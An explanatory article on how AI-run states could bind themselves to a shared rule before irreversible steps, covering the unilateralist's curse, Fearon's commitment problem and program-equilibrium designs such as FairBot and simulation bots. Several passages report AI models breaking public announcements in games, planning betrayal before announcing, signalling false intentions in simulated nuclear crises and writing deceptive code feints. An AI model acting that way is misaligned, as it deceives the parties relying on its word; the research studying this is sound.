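# Verifiable commitment to a shared decision rule among powers run by AI

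## The shared rule, and why a promise to follow it is not enough

A verifiable commitment to a shared decision rule is an arrangement among several powers, meaning states or similar actors that control their own force and resources. Each power could take an irreversible step that affects them all. The shared decision rule is a fixed procedure that turns their separate judgments into one decision, to act or to refrain, that binds them all. The commitment is verifiable if each power can check that the others have bound themselves. The subject draws on game theory, the theory of war and computer science.

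In the powers discussed here, AI systems make the main decisions, including those about the use of force. No state works this way today, though *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) notes that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring AI as an aid to judgment in crises. Having a program make the decisions matters for promises because other powers might in principle read, copy or test the program, which they cannot do with a president's mind.

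The irreversible steps include releasing an engineered organism that spreads through wild populations, publishing the design of a new weapon, launching a first strike, and switching on an AI system that its makers may be unable to switch off. Any one power can take such a step without help. Acting alone means taking it without approval under the shared rule.

### The unilateralist's curse

A shared rule would be useful even to powers that want exactly the same things. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty nations that can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate aerosols. Nineteen judge the idea harmful, but the twentieth thinks the benefits are larger than the costs and sprays, which lowers the temperature for everyone. All twenty may have been equally careful and well-meaning, but the most optimistic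 nation made the decision for all of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the value of the goods. One of their historical cases is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, which many others could have done but had not.

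In their model, a step has a true value V, which may be negative. Each of N agents estimates V with an independent random error and takes the step if the estimate is positive. If V is negative and p is the chance that one agent wrongly estimates it as positive, the chance that at least one agent takes the step is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows.

Suppose five powers each estimate the value of a step whose true value is −1, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A power mistakes the step for a good one when its error exceeds +1, which happens about 16% of the time. All five judge correctly with probability 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42%, so if any power may act on its own positive estimate, at least one takes the harmful step about 58% of the time. If the step goes ahead only when at least three of the five estimate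 its value as positive, three powers must make the same mistake, which happens about 3% of the time. The rule also lets most good steps through. When the true value is +1, at least three of the five approve the step 97% of the time.

These numbers hold only if the errors are independent, and the errors of powers run by AI may not be. If all five used copies of one model and fed it the same data, they would all make the same errors, and the harmful step would go ahead 16% of the time with or without the vote.

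The curse may also matter less in practice than in theory. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but notes that existing institutions already contain the problem in many areas. For example, a researcher who finds a promising but possibly toxic drug molecule should pass it on, because later trials are designed to catch the danger. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and places future AI in all three groups. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing that people who acted against the consensus have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may look that way, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as an example. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that older societies strongly discouraged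 independent action in other ways, which the curse may have usefully offset. The objection is weaker against a rule that covers only irreversible steps, because a step wrongly refused can usually be put to the vote again later, though with a delay.

### When powers can manage without binding themselves

If the five powers share the same values and trust each other's estimates, they don't need a commitment, because they can pool their data and act on the joint estimate. They can even correct the error without communicating. Each power judges what the step is probably worth as if its own estimate were the highest of the five, because its decision changes the outcome only in that case. The highest of five estimates is probably too high, so the power requires a higher figure before it acts.

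Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much higher the threshold should be for agents who start out believing that the value follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. If all five powers in the example used a threshold of 1, the chance that at least one would take the harmful step would fall from 58% to about 11%. Since they all want the same result, none has a reason to depart from the threshold that is best for them jointly.

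Bostrom and his co-authors doubt that humans could carry out this reasoning in practice. AI systems might do the arithmetic easily, but each power must also know how many others could act, how noisy their estimates are, and that they are using the same method. If four powers keep to the threshold of 1 and the fifth acts on any positive estimate, the chance of the harmful step rises back to about 23%.

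A vote is just as vulnerable to a power that ignores the result. Bostrom and his co-authors describe five nations, four of which agree to abide by a majority vote on a geoengineering project. The fifth also wants to vote, but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They suggest that the four might fairly exclude it, because it would influence their decision while giving up none of its own freedom. But excluding it would not stop it from acting. With the numbers above, one such power among five raises the chance of the harmful step under the three-of-five rule from 3% to about 17%, slightly more than if that power were the only one able to act.

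### The temptation to act alone

Powers with different values have a stronger reason to ignore the rule than mere confidence in their own judgment. A step that is bad on the whole may be good for whoever takes it first. The simplest case has two powers, A and B, and these payoffs, in arbitrary units:

| | B keeps the rule | B acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 2 for A, 2 for B | −1 for A, 3 for B |
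| **A acts alone** | 3 for A, −1 for B | 0 for A, 0 for B |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B keeps the rule, A gets 3 by acting alone and 2 by keeping it too. If B acts alone, A gets 0 by also acting alone and −1 by keeping the rule. A therefore gains 1 by acting alone in either case, out of greed in the first and fear of being pre-empted in the second. The same is true for B, so both act alone and get 0, when they could have had 2 each by keeping the rule. More confidence in B doesn't change A's incentive, because acting alone is better by 1 whether A thinks B's chance of keeping the rule is 10% or 99%.

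Small changes in the payoffs would remove the difficulty. If acting alone against a power that keeps the rule brought only 1, each power would prefer to keep the rule as long as it thought the other more likely than not to do the same, and an honest conversation might settle the matter. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and the outcome similarly depends on the stakes. Pausing is each state's own best choice once the risk of catastrophe passes a threshold. If the risk is below that threshold for both, the only stable outcome is a race. Two powers that both believed the risk was above the threshold would need little more than good communication. But each would have to know that the other believed it too, and a power that puts the risk lower still faces the payoffs in the table above.

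In that table a promise changes nothing. Game theorists use the term cheap talk for announcements that bind nobody and don't change the payoffs, and current AI models often depart from such announcements. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models in six simple games. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then let it choose in private. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. They did so 73% of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, and 38% of the time when they could gain only by hurting it. The 38% figure is the relevant one for the payoffs above, because acting alone cuts the total from 4 to 2. The experimenters wrote the announcements themselves and instructed the models to maximise their payout, so the result shows what to expect from a system that pursues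 its owner's advantage but is little guide to one trained to keep its word.

### Why repetition does not help

When people or firms resist this temptation, it is usually because they expect to deal with each other again. If A and B faced the same choice every year, and each stopped cooperating for good after one betrayal, a power that acted alone would get 3 once and 0 afterwards, while a power that kept the rule would get 2 every year. Keeping the rule is then at least as good as breaking it if a power values a payoff next year at least a third as much as the same payoff this year.

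An irreversible step may leave the other side no chance to respond. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Tit-for-tat doesn't help, however long they expect to live side by side, because the one who is betrayed is killed before he can retaliate.

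Experiments with AI models show how much the first round may matter. In a follow-up study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let models write their own announcements and play ten rounds in groups of five. In one game, the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. Claude Opus 4.6 broke its announcement every time in the first round, 6% of the time in the second, and between 12% and 28% of the time after that. GPT-5.2 broke its announcement more than 90% of the time in every round, and its private plans nearly always included the break before it made the announcement. Not every broken announcement was a betrayal (Llama 4 Maverick kept announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one), and the rates varied enormously from game to game. Still, Claude became more honest in this game only after seeing the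 results of a first round, and an irreversible step leaves no later round in which to apply what was learned.

A system's past restraint may also be a poor guide to what it will do under pressure. Payne had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, choosing a public signal and a private action each turn. The models sometimes signalled intentions they did not mean to follow. One model that seemed passive in open-ended games became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline.

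### Two reasons why states miss deals they would both prefer

Fearon's gunslinger example is part of a larger argument about why wars happen. Fighting is destructive, so there should always be a settlement that leaves both sides better off than a war would. Fearon asks what stops rational states from reaching one, and finds two main answers.

The first is private information. A state knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and it gains in bargaining by exaggerating them. Before the war of 1904, Japan knew that its army was better than Russia thought. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had said so, and if Japan had explained its war plans to prove it, the plans would have been less likely to succeed.

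The second answer is the commitment problem, which would remain even if neither side had any secrets. Both states can see a settlement they would prefer to war, but they can also see that one of them will later have reason to break it. Fearon gives an exact condition for the case where striking first is an advantage. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 in total. State A wins a war with probability *f* if it attacks first and *s* if it is attacked, and war costs the two states *a* and *b*. A has no reason to attack if its share is at least *f* − *a*, and B has no reason to attack if A's share is at most *s* + *b*. If *f* is 0.7, *s* is 0.3 and each side's cost is 0.1, A's share would have to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.4, so no division is safe from attack. If each side's cost is 0.25 instead, any share for A between 0.45 and 0.55 will hold.

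Fearon thinks that first-strike advantages have seldom been large enough to cause a war by themselves, and that even the leaders of July 1914 did not reason this way. More often, a declining state has attacked a rising one because the rising state could not commit to restraint once it was strong. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that a large, rapid shift in power underlies both cases. A state that negotiates when it could strike gives its rival the chance to strike first, which is itself a shift in power. In Powell's model of a rising rival, if war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, patient states will fight whenever waiting would raise the rival's chance of victory by more than 25 percentage points. An advance in AI could plausibly cause a shift of that size. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to the period before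 one state develops superintelligence, and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mostly because of the commitment problem.

The two problems need different remedies because better information can solve only the first. Powell notes that after a few years of a long civil war, the two sides usually know each other's strength and resolve quite well, yet keep fighting. In 1939, Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. Similarly, even if A and B published all their estimates and intentions, the payoffs in the table would not change.

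Powell compares the missing piece to binding arbitration. If two firms in a dispute have about the same chances of winning either way, both will prefer an arbitrator to an expensive trial, but only if the loser cannot ignore the ruling and go to court anyway. The three-of-five rule is a kind of arbitration among powers, but the losing power can ignore the ruling.

### What makes a commitment credible

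A credible commitment is a promise that others have good reason to believe its maker will keep, even when breaking it would benefit the maker. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines the term by belief alone, calling a commitment credible when other actors believe that its maker will follow through. Requiring good reason is safer, because a power that believes a false promise ends up with −1. The maker must be bound to the promise, and the others must be able to tell that it is. The standard example, also used in Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, is the driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window, which works only if the other driver sees it happen.

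For powers run by AI, Fearon's two problems are linked. Binding the decision system would deal with the commitment problem, but whether a power has really bound its system is private information, and a power that hasn't has a strong incentive to pretend it has.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) divides the devices that bind an actor into soft ones, which change its incentives, and hard ones, which remove options. In the table, a soft device would be enough if it imposed any penalty greater than 1 for acting alone, because keeping the rule would then be the better choice whatever the other power did. But someone must still be strong enough to impose the penalty after the step has been taken. No court can do this between states, though some writers hope that an AI system could. A hard device, such as a decision system that cannot order the step without three approvals, does not depend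 on anyone imposing a penalty afterwards.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that the ability to make binding commitments also enables extortion and brinkmanship, and that such commitments can be impossible to undo when circumstances change. A power could probably use the same devices that bind it to the three-of-five rule to commit itself to carrying out a threat.

A power that binds itself first, and unconditionally, runs another risk, because it gets −1 if the other does not follow. It would do better to bind itself on condition that the other does the same. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* observes that a set of such conditional commitments, each made separately, can be equivalent to one unconditional joint commitment. Each of the five powers would commit to obeying the three-of-five rule provided that the other four had made the same commitment. Programs able to read one another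 could check this condition for themselves, which is the idea behind program equilibrium.

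## Writing commitments that depend on the other side's program

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. The program receives the text of the other players' programs as input and chooses an action for its player. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave the idea its standard form, starting from John von Neumann's point in the 1940s that a computer program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare.

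Suppose that A and B, the two powers in the payoff table above, each let a program decide whether to keep the shared rule (cooperate, in game theory) or act alone (defect). If neither program's choice depended on the other program, acting alone would still give each power a higher payoff. But a program can also read the other program and choose accordingly. If B submits a program that will act alone, A's program can respond before either power acts, whereas Fearon's gunslinger has to wait for the shot.

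A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs in which no player can raise its expected payoff by changing its program while the others keep theirs. Two programs that always act alone meet this condition, and each player gets 0. In the useful equilibria, both programs keep the rule and each player gets 2. Researchers have found several ways to write such programs. All of them assume that the text A reads is the program B will run, which the powers would have to check separately.

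### Comparing the two texts

The oldest design has a single instruction: keep the rule if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise act alone. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this design CliqueBot and reports that McAfee and Howard each described it in the 1980s.

If A and B both submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each power earns 2. If B submits anything else, the texts differ and A's program acts alone. B then earns 0 if its own program also acts alone, and −1 if it keeps the rule. Both are worse than 2, so B has no reason to switch, and the same is true for A.

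Tennenholtz extends the design to any number of players. Five powers, for example, would each submit the same program, which lists every power's agreed action and the punishment for each power if it deviates. If all five texts match, every program carries out its part of the agreement. If one power's text differs, the other four programs hold that power to its threat point, which is the most it can get when the others try to minimize its payoff. In the two-power table the threat point is 0, because B can always get 0 by acting alone and A can prevent it from getting more.

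This construction proves what game theorists call a folk theorem. The payoffs that players can reach in a program equilibrium are exactly those that some combination of their actions can produce and that give each player at least its threat point. Players may randomise, but only independently of one another. Patient players who meet repeatedly can reach a similar range of outcomes, and *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007) examines how players who meet only once could do as well. That paper is an early version of the commitment folk theorem that Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet published in 2010. They prove a similar result for two players using commitment devices in general, including contracts and company policies as well as software. Critch, Dennis and Russell note in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) that Tennenholtz's programs may randomise while they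 run, whereas Kalai and his co-authors have the designers randomise over which device to submit. The 2010 paper also lets each designer decide whether to reveal its device.

The folk theorems show that keeping the rule can be stable, but so can many other outcomes. For example, A and B could submit programs under which A always keeps the rule and B acts alone half the time. A would earn 0.5 and B 2.5. If A switched to another program, B's program would act alone every time and A would earn at most 0, so A is better off accepting the bad deal. The theorems don't determine which equilibrium the powers will choose. Tennenholtz's punishments also deter only a power that deviates by itself, so two powers that changed their programs together might both gain.

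A more immediate difficulty is that the texts must match exactly. Interviewed in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld points out that one extra space in one program is enough to break the agreement. So is a change of order. If A writes "if the programs are the same, keep the rule, otherwise act alone" and B writes "if the programs are different, act alone, otherwise keep the rule", the programs mean the same thing but their texts differ, so both powers take the irreversible step.

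Two powers that can talk could agree on a text in advance, but it would have to cover everything that could affect the decision, and they are unlikely to run identical decision systems. Even if they did, any software update would break the match unless both installed it at the same moment. A program could instead carry a list of approved texts, but its designers would have to do all the reasoning about which ones belong. Barasz and colleagues compare a world of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

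Looser comparisons of text are easy to fool. In the same interview, Oesterheld recalls a tournament from about 2014 in which many programs checked the opponent's text for a particular word as a sign of cooperation. As he remembers it, the winning program contained the right words but defected.

### Proving what the other program will do

FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues study, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will keep the rule with it, however that program is written. If it finds one, it keeps the rule, and otherwise it acts alone. As long as the axioms behind the proofs are sound, the other program will keep the rule whenever FairBot proves that it will, so FairBot never earns −1.

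When both powers submit FairBot, both programs keep the rule, a result that Barasz and colleagues credit to Vladimir Slepnev. This outcome is harder to see because each program keeps the rule only if it can prove that the other will. That condition can seem to lead to a standoff, or to an endless regress in which each program reasons about the other's reasoning.

The explanation is Löb's theorem, which concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The notation □S means "S has a proof in the system". Löb's theorem states that if the system can prove □S → S ("if S has a proof, then S is true"), it can also prove S. Let P be the statement "A's program keeps the rule" and Q be "B's program keeps the rule".

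1. From the text of the two programs, the system can prove □Q → P and □P → Q. Each program keeps the rule if there is a proof that the other does.
2. A proof that both programs keep the rule contains a proof about each of them, so □(P and Q) → (□P and □Q).
3. Together these give □(P and Q) → (P and Q). If there is a proof that both keep the rule, then both do.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "P and Q" outright.
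5. Both programs search for such a proof, find it, and keep the rule.

Löb's theorem has a short proof. It assumes that the system can prove □S → S, which means "if S has a proof, then S". The proof uses a sentence Ψ that means "if Ψ has a proof, then S". Logicians can construct such self-referring sentences in arithmetic. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then there is a proof of what Ψ means, "if Ψ has a proof, then S". There is also a proof that Ψ has a proof, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that arithmetic can carry out. Together these give a proof of S, and S then follows from □S → S. So if Ψ has a proof, then S, which is exactly what Ψ means. The system can carry out this whole argument itself, so Ψ does have a proof, and S follows.

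FairBot fixes CliqueBot's fragility. Two versions of FairBot keep the rule with each other even if their makers wrote them in different programming languages, and often even if they use different axioms. The argument extends to five powers if each program keeps the rule whenever it can prove that the other four will. A proof that all five keep the rule also proves that any four of them do, so the same reasoning shows that all five will keep it. But the programs must already agree on which outcome they are trying to prove. Barasz and colleagues leave open how three programs would agree on dividing a prize that they lose unless a majority approves the split.

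#### Whether to exploit a power that always keeps the rule

FairBot also keeps the rule with a program that always keeps it, earning 2 when it could have earned 3 by acting alone. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw and design PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot keeps the rule only if it can prove that the other program will keep the rule with it and would act alone against a program that always acts alone.

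For the second proof, PrudentBot needs a slightly stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. When it faces FairBot, it must prove that FairBot would act alone against a constant defector. This requires showing that FairBot's search would find no proof of the false statement that the defector keeps the rule. Peano arithmetic cannot show this, because it cannot prove its own consistency. With the extra axiom, PrudentBot keeps the rule with FairBot and with copies of itself, and earns 3 against the unconditional program. Barasz and colleagues show that some test of how the other program treats a third program is necessary. A program in their framework that reasons only about how the other program treats it cannot distinguish FairBot from the unconditional program, since both provably keep the rule with it.

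"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" defends exploiting unconditional cooperators on the grounds that many things behave like them without being partners. For example, a person with a cold owes the virus nothing for not mutating into something worse. The argument applies less well to powers that share a rule, because a power that always keeps the rule is doing what it requires, yet PrudentBot would respond by taking the irreversible step. But if every power used a program like FairBot, none would lose anything by switching to unconditional cooperation, and a defector could then exploit those that had switched. A treaty could avoid both problems by requiring every power to submit a conditional program.

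#### Limited searches

As defined, FairBot may search forever. Critch and colleagues study programs that check every possible proof of up to k characters and then stop. The bounded version of FairBot is called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", keeps the rule unless it can prove that the other side will act alone. Against a program that always acts alone, CupodBot's result depends on k. With a limit of ten characters, it finds no proof, because none is that short, so it keeps the rule and earns −1. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof, acts alone and earns 0.

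A bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that two DupocBots have a fairly short proof that both will cooperate, so for large enough k they find it, cooperate and earn 2 each. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two programs would do, around 95% guessed that the searches would run out and both would defect. By the same argument from Löb's theorem, two CupodBots find a proof that both will defect, so they defect and earn 0 each. The design that cooperates by default therefore does worse against a copy of itself. This makes it safer for powers to write "we will keep the rule once we can prove that you will" than "we will keep the rule unless we can prove that you won't".

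A program can also rely on a weaker proof. Critch and colleagues describe one that keeps the rule if it can prove "if I keep the rule, the other program will too". The five powers began with this conditional commitment. Two such programs keep the rule with each other, though one might expect them to wait for each other indefinitely. Such a program also keeps the rule with DupocBot.

Critch and colleagues could not establish what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, but they suspected that DupocBot would act alone and CupodBot would keep the rule. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program turns it into the other, which suggests that the two must do opposite things. If they do, DupocBot must be the one that acts alone, since it never keeps the rule with a program that acts alone. This argument is not a proof because the swap does not extend to the proof checker inside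 the programs, which might treat the two words differently.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solved the problem by building a proof system that treats the two actions symmetrically. Its only axiom about them is that one is the number 0 and the other is the number 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two actions in any proof therefore gives another proof of the same length, so DupocBot's search succeeds exactly when CupodBot's does. If both succeeded, DupocBot would keep the rule and CupodBot would act alone, but then DupocBot would have proved something false, which is impossible. So both searches fail, for every k, and each program falls back on its default. With the payoffs in the table, which Duclaux and colleagues also use, DupocBot earns 3 and CupodBot −1. They checked the result in Lean, a language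 in which a computer verifies every step of a proof.

They also compared eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and two that ignore their input. In some equilibria among these programs everyone cooperates, in others everyone defects, and in one both sides cooperate 11 times out of 18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each side submits DupocBot with a probability of at least one in nine, and no other program appears in all of them. When Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common, every population ended in full cooperation. That result assumes one answer to an unsolved question about the length of certain proofs. Under the opposite answer, 95.9% of the populations ended in full cooperation.

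The unsolved question affects which commitments a power can verify. Suppose B's program searches for a reason to act alone and keeps the rule if it finds none. To prove that B will keep the rule, A's program must prove that B's search fails, which may take a longer proof than A's limit allows. If B's program instead keeps the rule because a search succeeds, the proof it finds is the evidence that B will keep the rule. Powers that want others to be able to verify their programs should therefore write them to keep the rule only when a search succeeds.

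#### What can go wrong with proofs

Checking every text of up to k characters takes time that grows exponentially with k. This delay is avoidable in principle, because the theorems do not depend on the order of the search. Critch and colleagues note that both programs finish in a fraction of a second if the designers put the right proof at the top of the list. Each power could therefore publish a proof with its program, and the others would only have to check it.

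Such a proof may not be available. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, object that if the other program is a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output. DupocBot acts alone against a program it cannot analyse, even if that program would have kept the rule. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this, since it rewards powers for making their programs easy to verify. But if acting alone is irreversible, a failed search for a proof is an alarming reason to do it. Where time allows, a safer program would wait and ask for a better proof.

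### Running the other program

A program can also find out what another program will do by running it. A program that simply runs the other and copies its choice never finishes when it meets a copy of itself, because each run starts another. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by having the program keep the rule with a small probability ε, without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program with itself as the opponent and copies what that program does.

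Suppose both powers submit this program with ε = 0.05. A's program usually runs B's, which usually runs A's again, and so on, but each run has a 5% chance of keeping the rule immediately. Eventually one does, and each earlier run copies the choice of the run it started, until the original program also keeps the rule. On average this takes 19 test runs. Both programs always keep the rule, so each power earns 2.

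If B always acts alone instead, A's program keeps the rule only in the 5% of cases in which it does not test B's program. B earns 3 in those cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.15 on average. More generally, suppose A's program skips the test and keeps the rule with probability ε, and B's program keeps the rule with probability p. A's program then keeps the rule with total probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and B's expected payoff is 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p. As long as ε is below 2/3, this rises with p, so B does best by always keeping the rule. A smaller ε reduces what B can earn by always acting alone but requires more test runs. At ε = 0.01, B would earn 0.03 that way, and two copies of A's program need 99 test runs on average.

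Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The test runs serve as the earlier rounds. There is no second round after an irreversible step, but the programs can play any number of simulated rounds before anyone takes it.

The designs earn different amounts on the payoff table, depending on what they meet:

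| Program | Exact copy | Same design, different wording | Always keeps the rule | Always acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **PrudentBot** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **Simulation, ε = 0.05** | 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.05 |

The simulating program is the only one of the four that a defector can exploit, though the average loss is small. A power might still object to a 5% chance of keeping the rule with a rival that is about to attack. The program only has to run the other program, not analyze it, so it can handle a neural network as easily as ten lines of code, but it works only if the other program behaves the same way in a test run as in the real decision. The powers don't all have to choose the same method. Oesterheld later showed, in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), that his program and FairBot-like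 programs keep the rule with each other, although PrudentBot needs a small adjustment.

### Simulation among five powers

With five powers, a program that bases its choice on what everyone else will do has to run four others. Suppose each program keeps the rule without running the others with probability ε, and otherwise runs all four. At ε = 0.05, each run starts 3.8 more on average, so the first program leads to about 14 runs in the second round and 55 in the third. Cooper and colleagues prove that whenever this average is greater than 1, the process has some chance of never ending. Here it ends only about 5% of the time, almost always because the first program keeps the rule without running the others. To bring the average down to 1, ε would have to be 0.75, and every program would then keep the rule three times out of four whatever the others did.

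A simple way around this is for each program to run only one other program, chosen at random, and copy its action. Cooper and colleagues show that this works in a three-player prisoner's dilemma when ε is at most 1/3. One player's defection spreads to the others often enough to make defecting unprofitable. The method works because the punishment falls on everybody, so no program has to identify the defector. It can fail if the punishment has to fall on one player. Suppose A's program runs B's, and the test run shows B acting alone. B may have broken the rule, or B's program may have run C's and responded to a violation by C. A cannot tell from one test run whether to punish B or C.

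Cooper and colleagues repair the design by giving all programs the same stream of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If ε is 0.05 and the stream begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.03, the count is two. The program then runs all five programs, including itself, on the stream with the first number removed, which makes their count one, and again with the first two removed, which makes their count zero. A program whose count is zero runs nothing and keeps the rule. A program with a higher count decides after looking at what all five did in each of these runs.

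The runs can never go deeper than the count, so the process always ends. But if every program repeated all the runs, the expected time would be infinite when ε is small, as Cooper and colleagues show. Most of the runs are duplicates, so if the programs store their results, they need only five different runs per stage, or about 95 in all on average at ε = 0.05. The record of earlier stages also shows who broke the rule first. A program cannot use its numbers to distinguish the real decision from a test run, because the stream looks the same in both.

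With a shared stream of random numbers, these programs can sustain almost everything that Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows, without requiring identical texts. They can also sustain outcomes that depend on players randomising together. The powers would need a source that none of them controls, because a power that could force the first number below ε would make all the other programs keep the rule without checking anyone else's program, and could then act alone.

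If each program has private random numbers instead, the runs still end, but some agreements become impossible. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who can split 30 gold pieces equally. A pirate who cheats while the others cooperate gets 14. Two pirates must hire a lawyer to enforce a fair split, which leaves each pirate with 9. A pirate's program can cheat three times out of four while the other two programs each detect it at most three quarters of the time, independently of each other. Often only one of them hires the lawyer, which achieves nothing, and the cheat earns more than 10 on average. No program that relies only on simulation can prevent this without shared random numbers.

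The problem does not arise if each player's choice changes every player's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the others do. The two-power table has this property, since acting alone always adds 1 to a power's own payoff and subtracts 3 from the other's. Many irreversible steps lack it because their effects depend on what others have done. For example, if one power releases a self-spreading organism, a second release may add little to the damage, so five powers deciding about such a step might well need the shared stream.

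### What language models do in program games

For a long time people wrote all the programs in these games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could read and write them. To test reading, they took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library and asked each model to predict from the code whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To stop the models from relying on names and comments, they also prepared versions without comments or meaningful class names, and versions in which random strings replaced every name.

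The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time without class names and 84% of the time with every name scrambled. Smaller models did much worse unless they reasoned step by step, which raised Mistral Small's score on the original code from 40% to 80%. All the models were less accurate at predicting strategies that involve chance. These models are now well over a year old, and current ones would probably score higher. But the task was easier than the one facing the powers, because nobody had written the strategies to deceive a reader.

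Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested writing by having copies of Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, play against each other with different instructions. Some were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Each copy wrote a program that took the opponent's code as input. They played ten matches, and after each one a copy could read its opponent's program and rewrite its own. The games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game in which players collect coins on a grid and can take coins that are worth more to the other player.

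The instructions changed what the models wrote. According to GPT-4o's classification of the programs, the cooperative copies mostly wrote defences against the opponent's previous program. The deceptive copies tried most often to exploit weaknesses, and only they regularly used feints, which are code meant mainly to mislead the reader. The deceptive and purely self-interested copies exploited the cooperative ones only moderately. In a simulation where successful types became more common, the purely self-interested type took over in the coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were stable.

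The experiment is limited evidence about commitments to an irreversible step. Both games lasted many rounds, and the models had ten chances to learn from each other, so much of the cooperation may have come from ordinary repetition. Consistent with this, the programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models soon dropped the code-reading parts and settled on variants of tit for tat. Powers facing an irreversible step would have no earlier matches to learn from and could rely only on each other's code.

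More recent evidence concerns how well AI can prove things about programs, as FairBot and DupocBot must. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean behind the results of Duclaux and colleagues, in about two months. The researchers supplied the definitions and the statements to prove, and Lean checked every step, so nobody had to trust the agents. But the programs they proved things about were only a few lines long, and running DupocBot's own proof search would have been impractical even for those.

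## Agreeing on one rule when each power prefers its own

Programs that read one another can keep many different shared rules stable, and the powers may not want the same one. In the earlier example, a three-of-five vote passes 3% of harmful steps and 97% of good ones. A four-of-five vote passes 0.3% of harmful steps and 82% of good ones. A power with many projects of its own will probably prefer the lower threshold, while a power that fears its neighbours' projects will prefer the higher one.

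The powers may also disagree about how much each vote should count. If the largest of five powers had three votes and the others one each, it would need only one other power's support to reach a majority of four. The others could outvote it only if all four agreed.

The folk theorems don't determine which of these rules the powers would settle on. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, trace the difficulty to disagreement about what would happen without a deal. In a game of chicken, the drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves. If each expects the other to swerve without a toss, both will refuse it, because each thinks they would be trading a sure win for an even chance of one. Asking the drivers what they expect doesn't help, since each gains by claiming to expect a win.

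### How two sound commitments can clash

The proof-based programs and the simulating program can all keep the rule with one another, so differences in how the powers check each other are not the main obstacle. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* gives the one condition. PrudentBot requires proof that the other program would act alone against a constant defector, and the simulating program with ε = 0.05 acts alone in that case only 95% of the time. Both programs keep the rule if 95% is enough for PrudentBot. If PrudentBot requires 99%, it acts alone, and the simulating program also acts alone 95% of the time.

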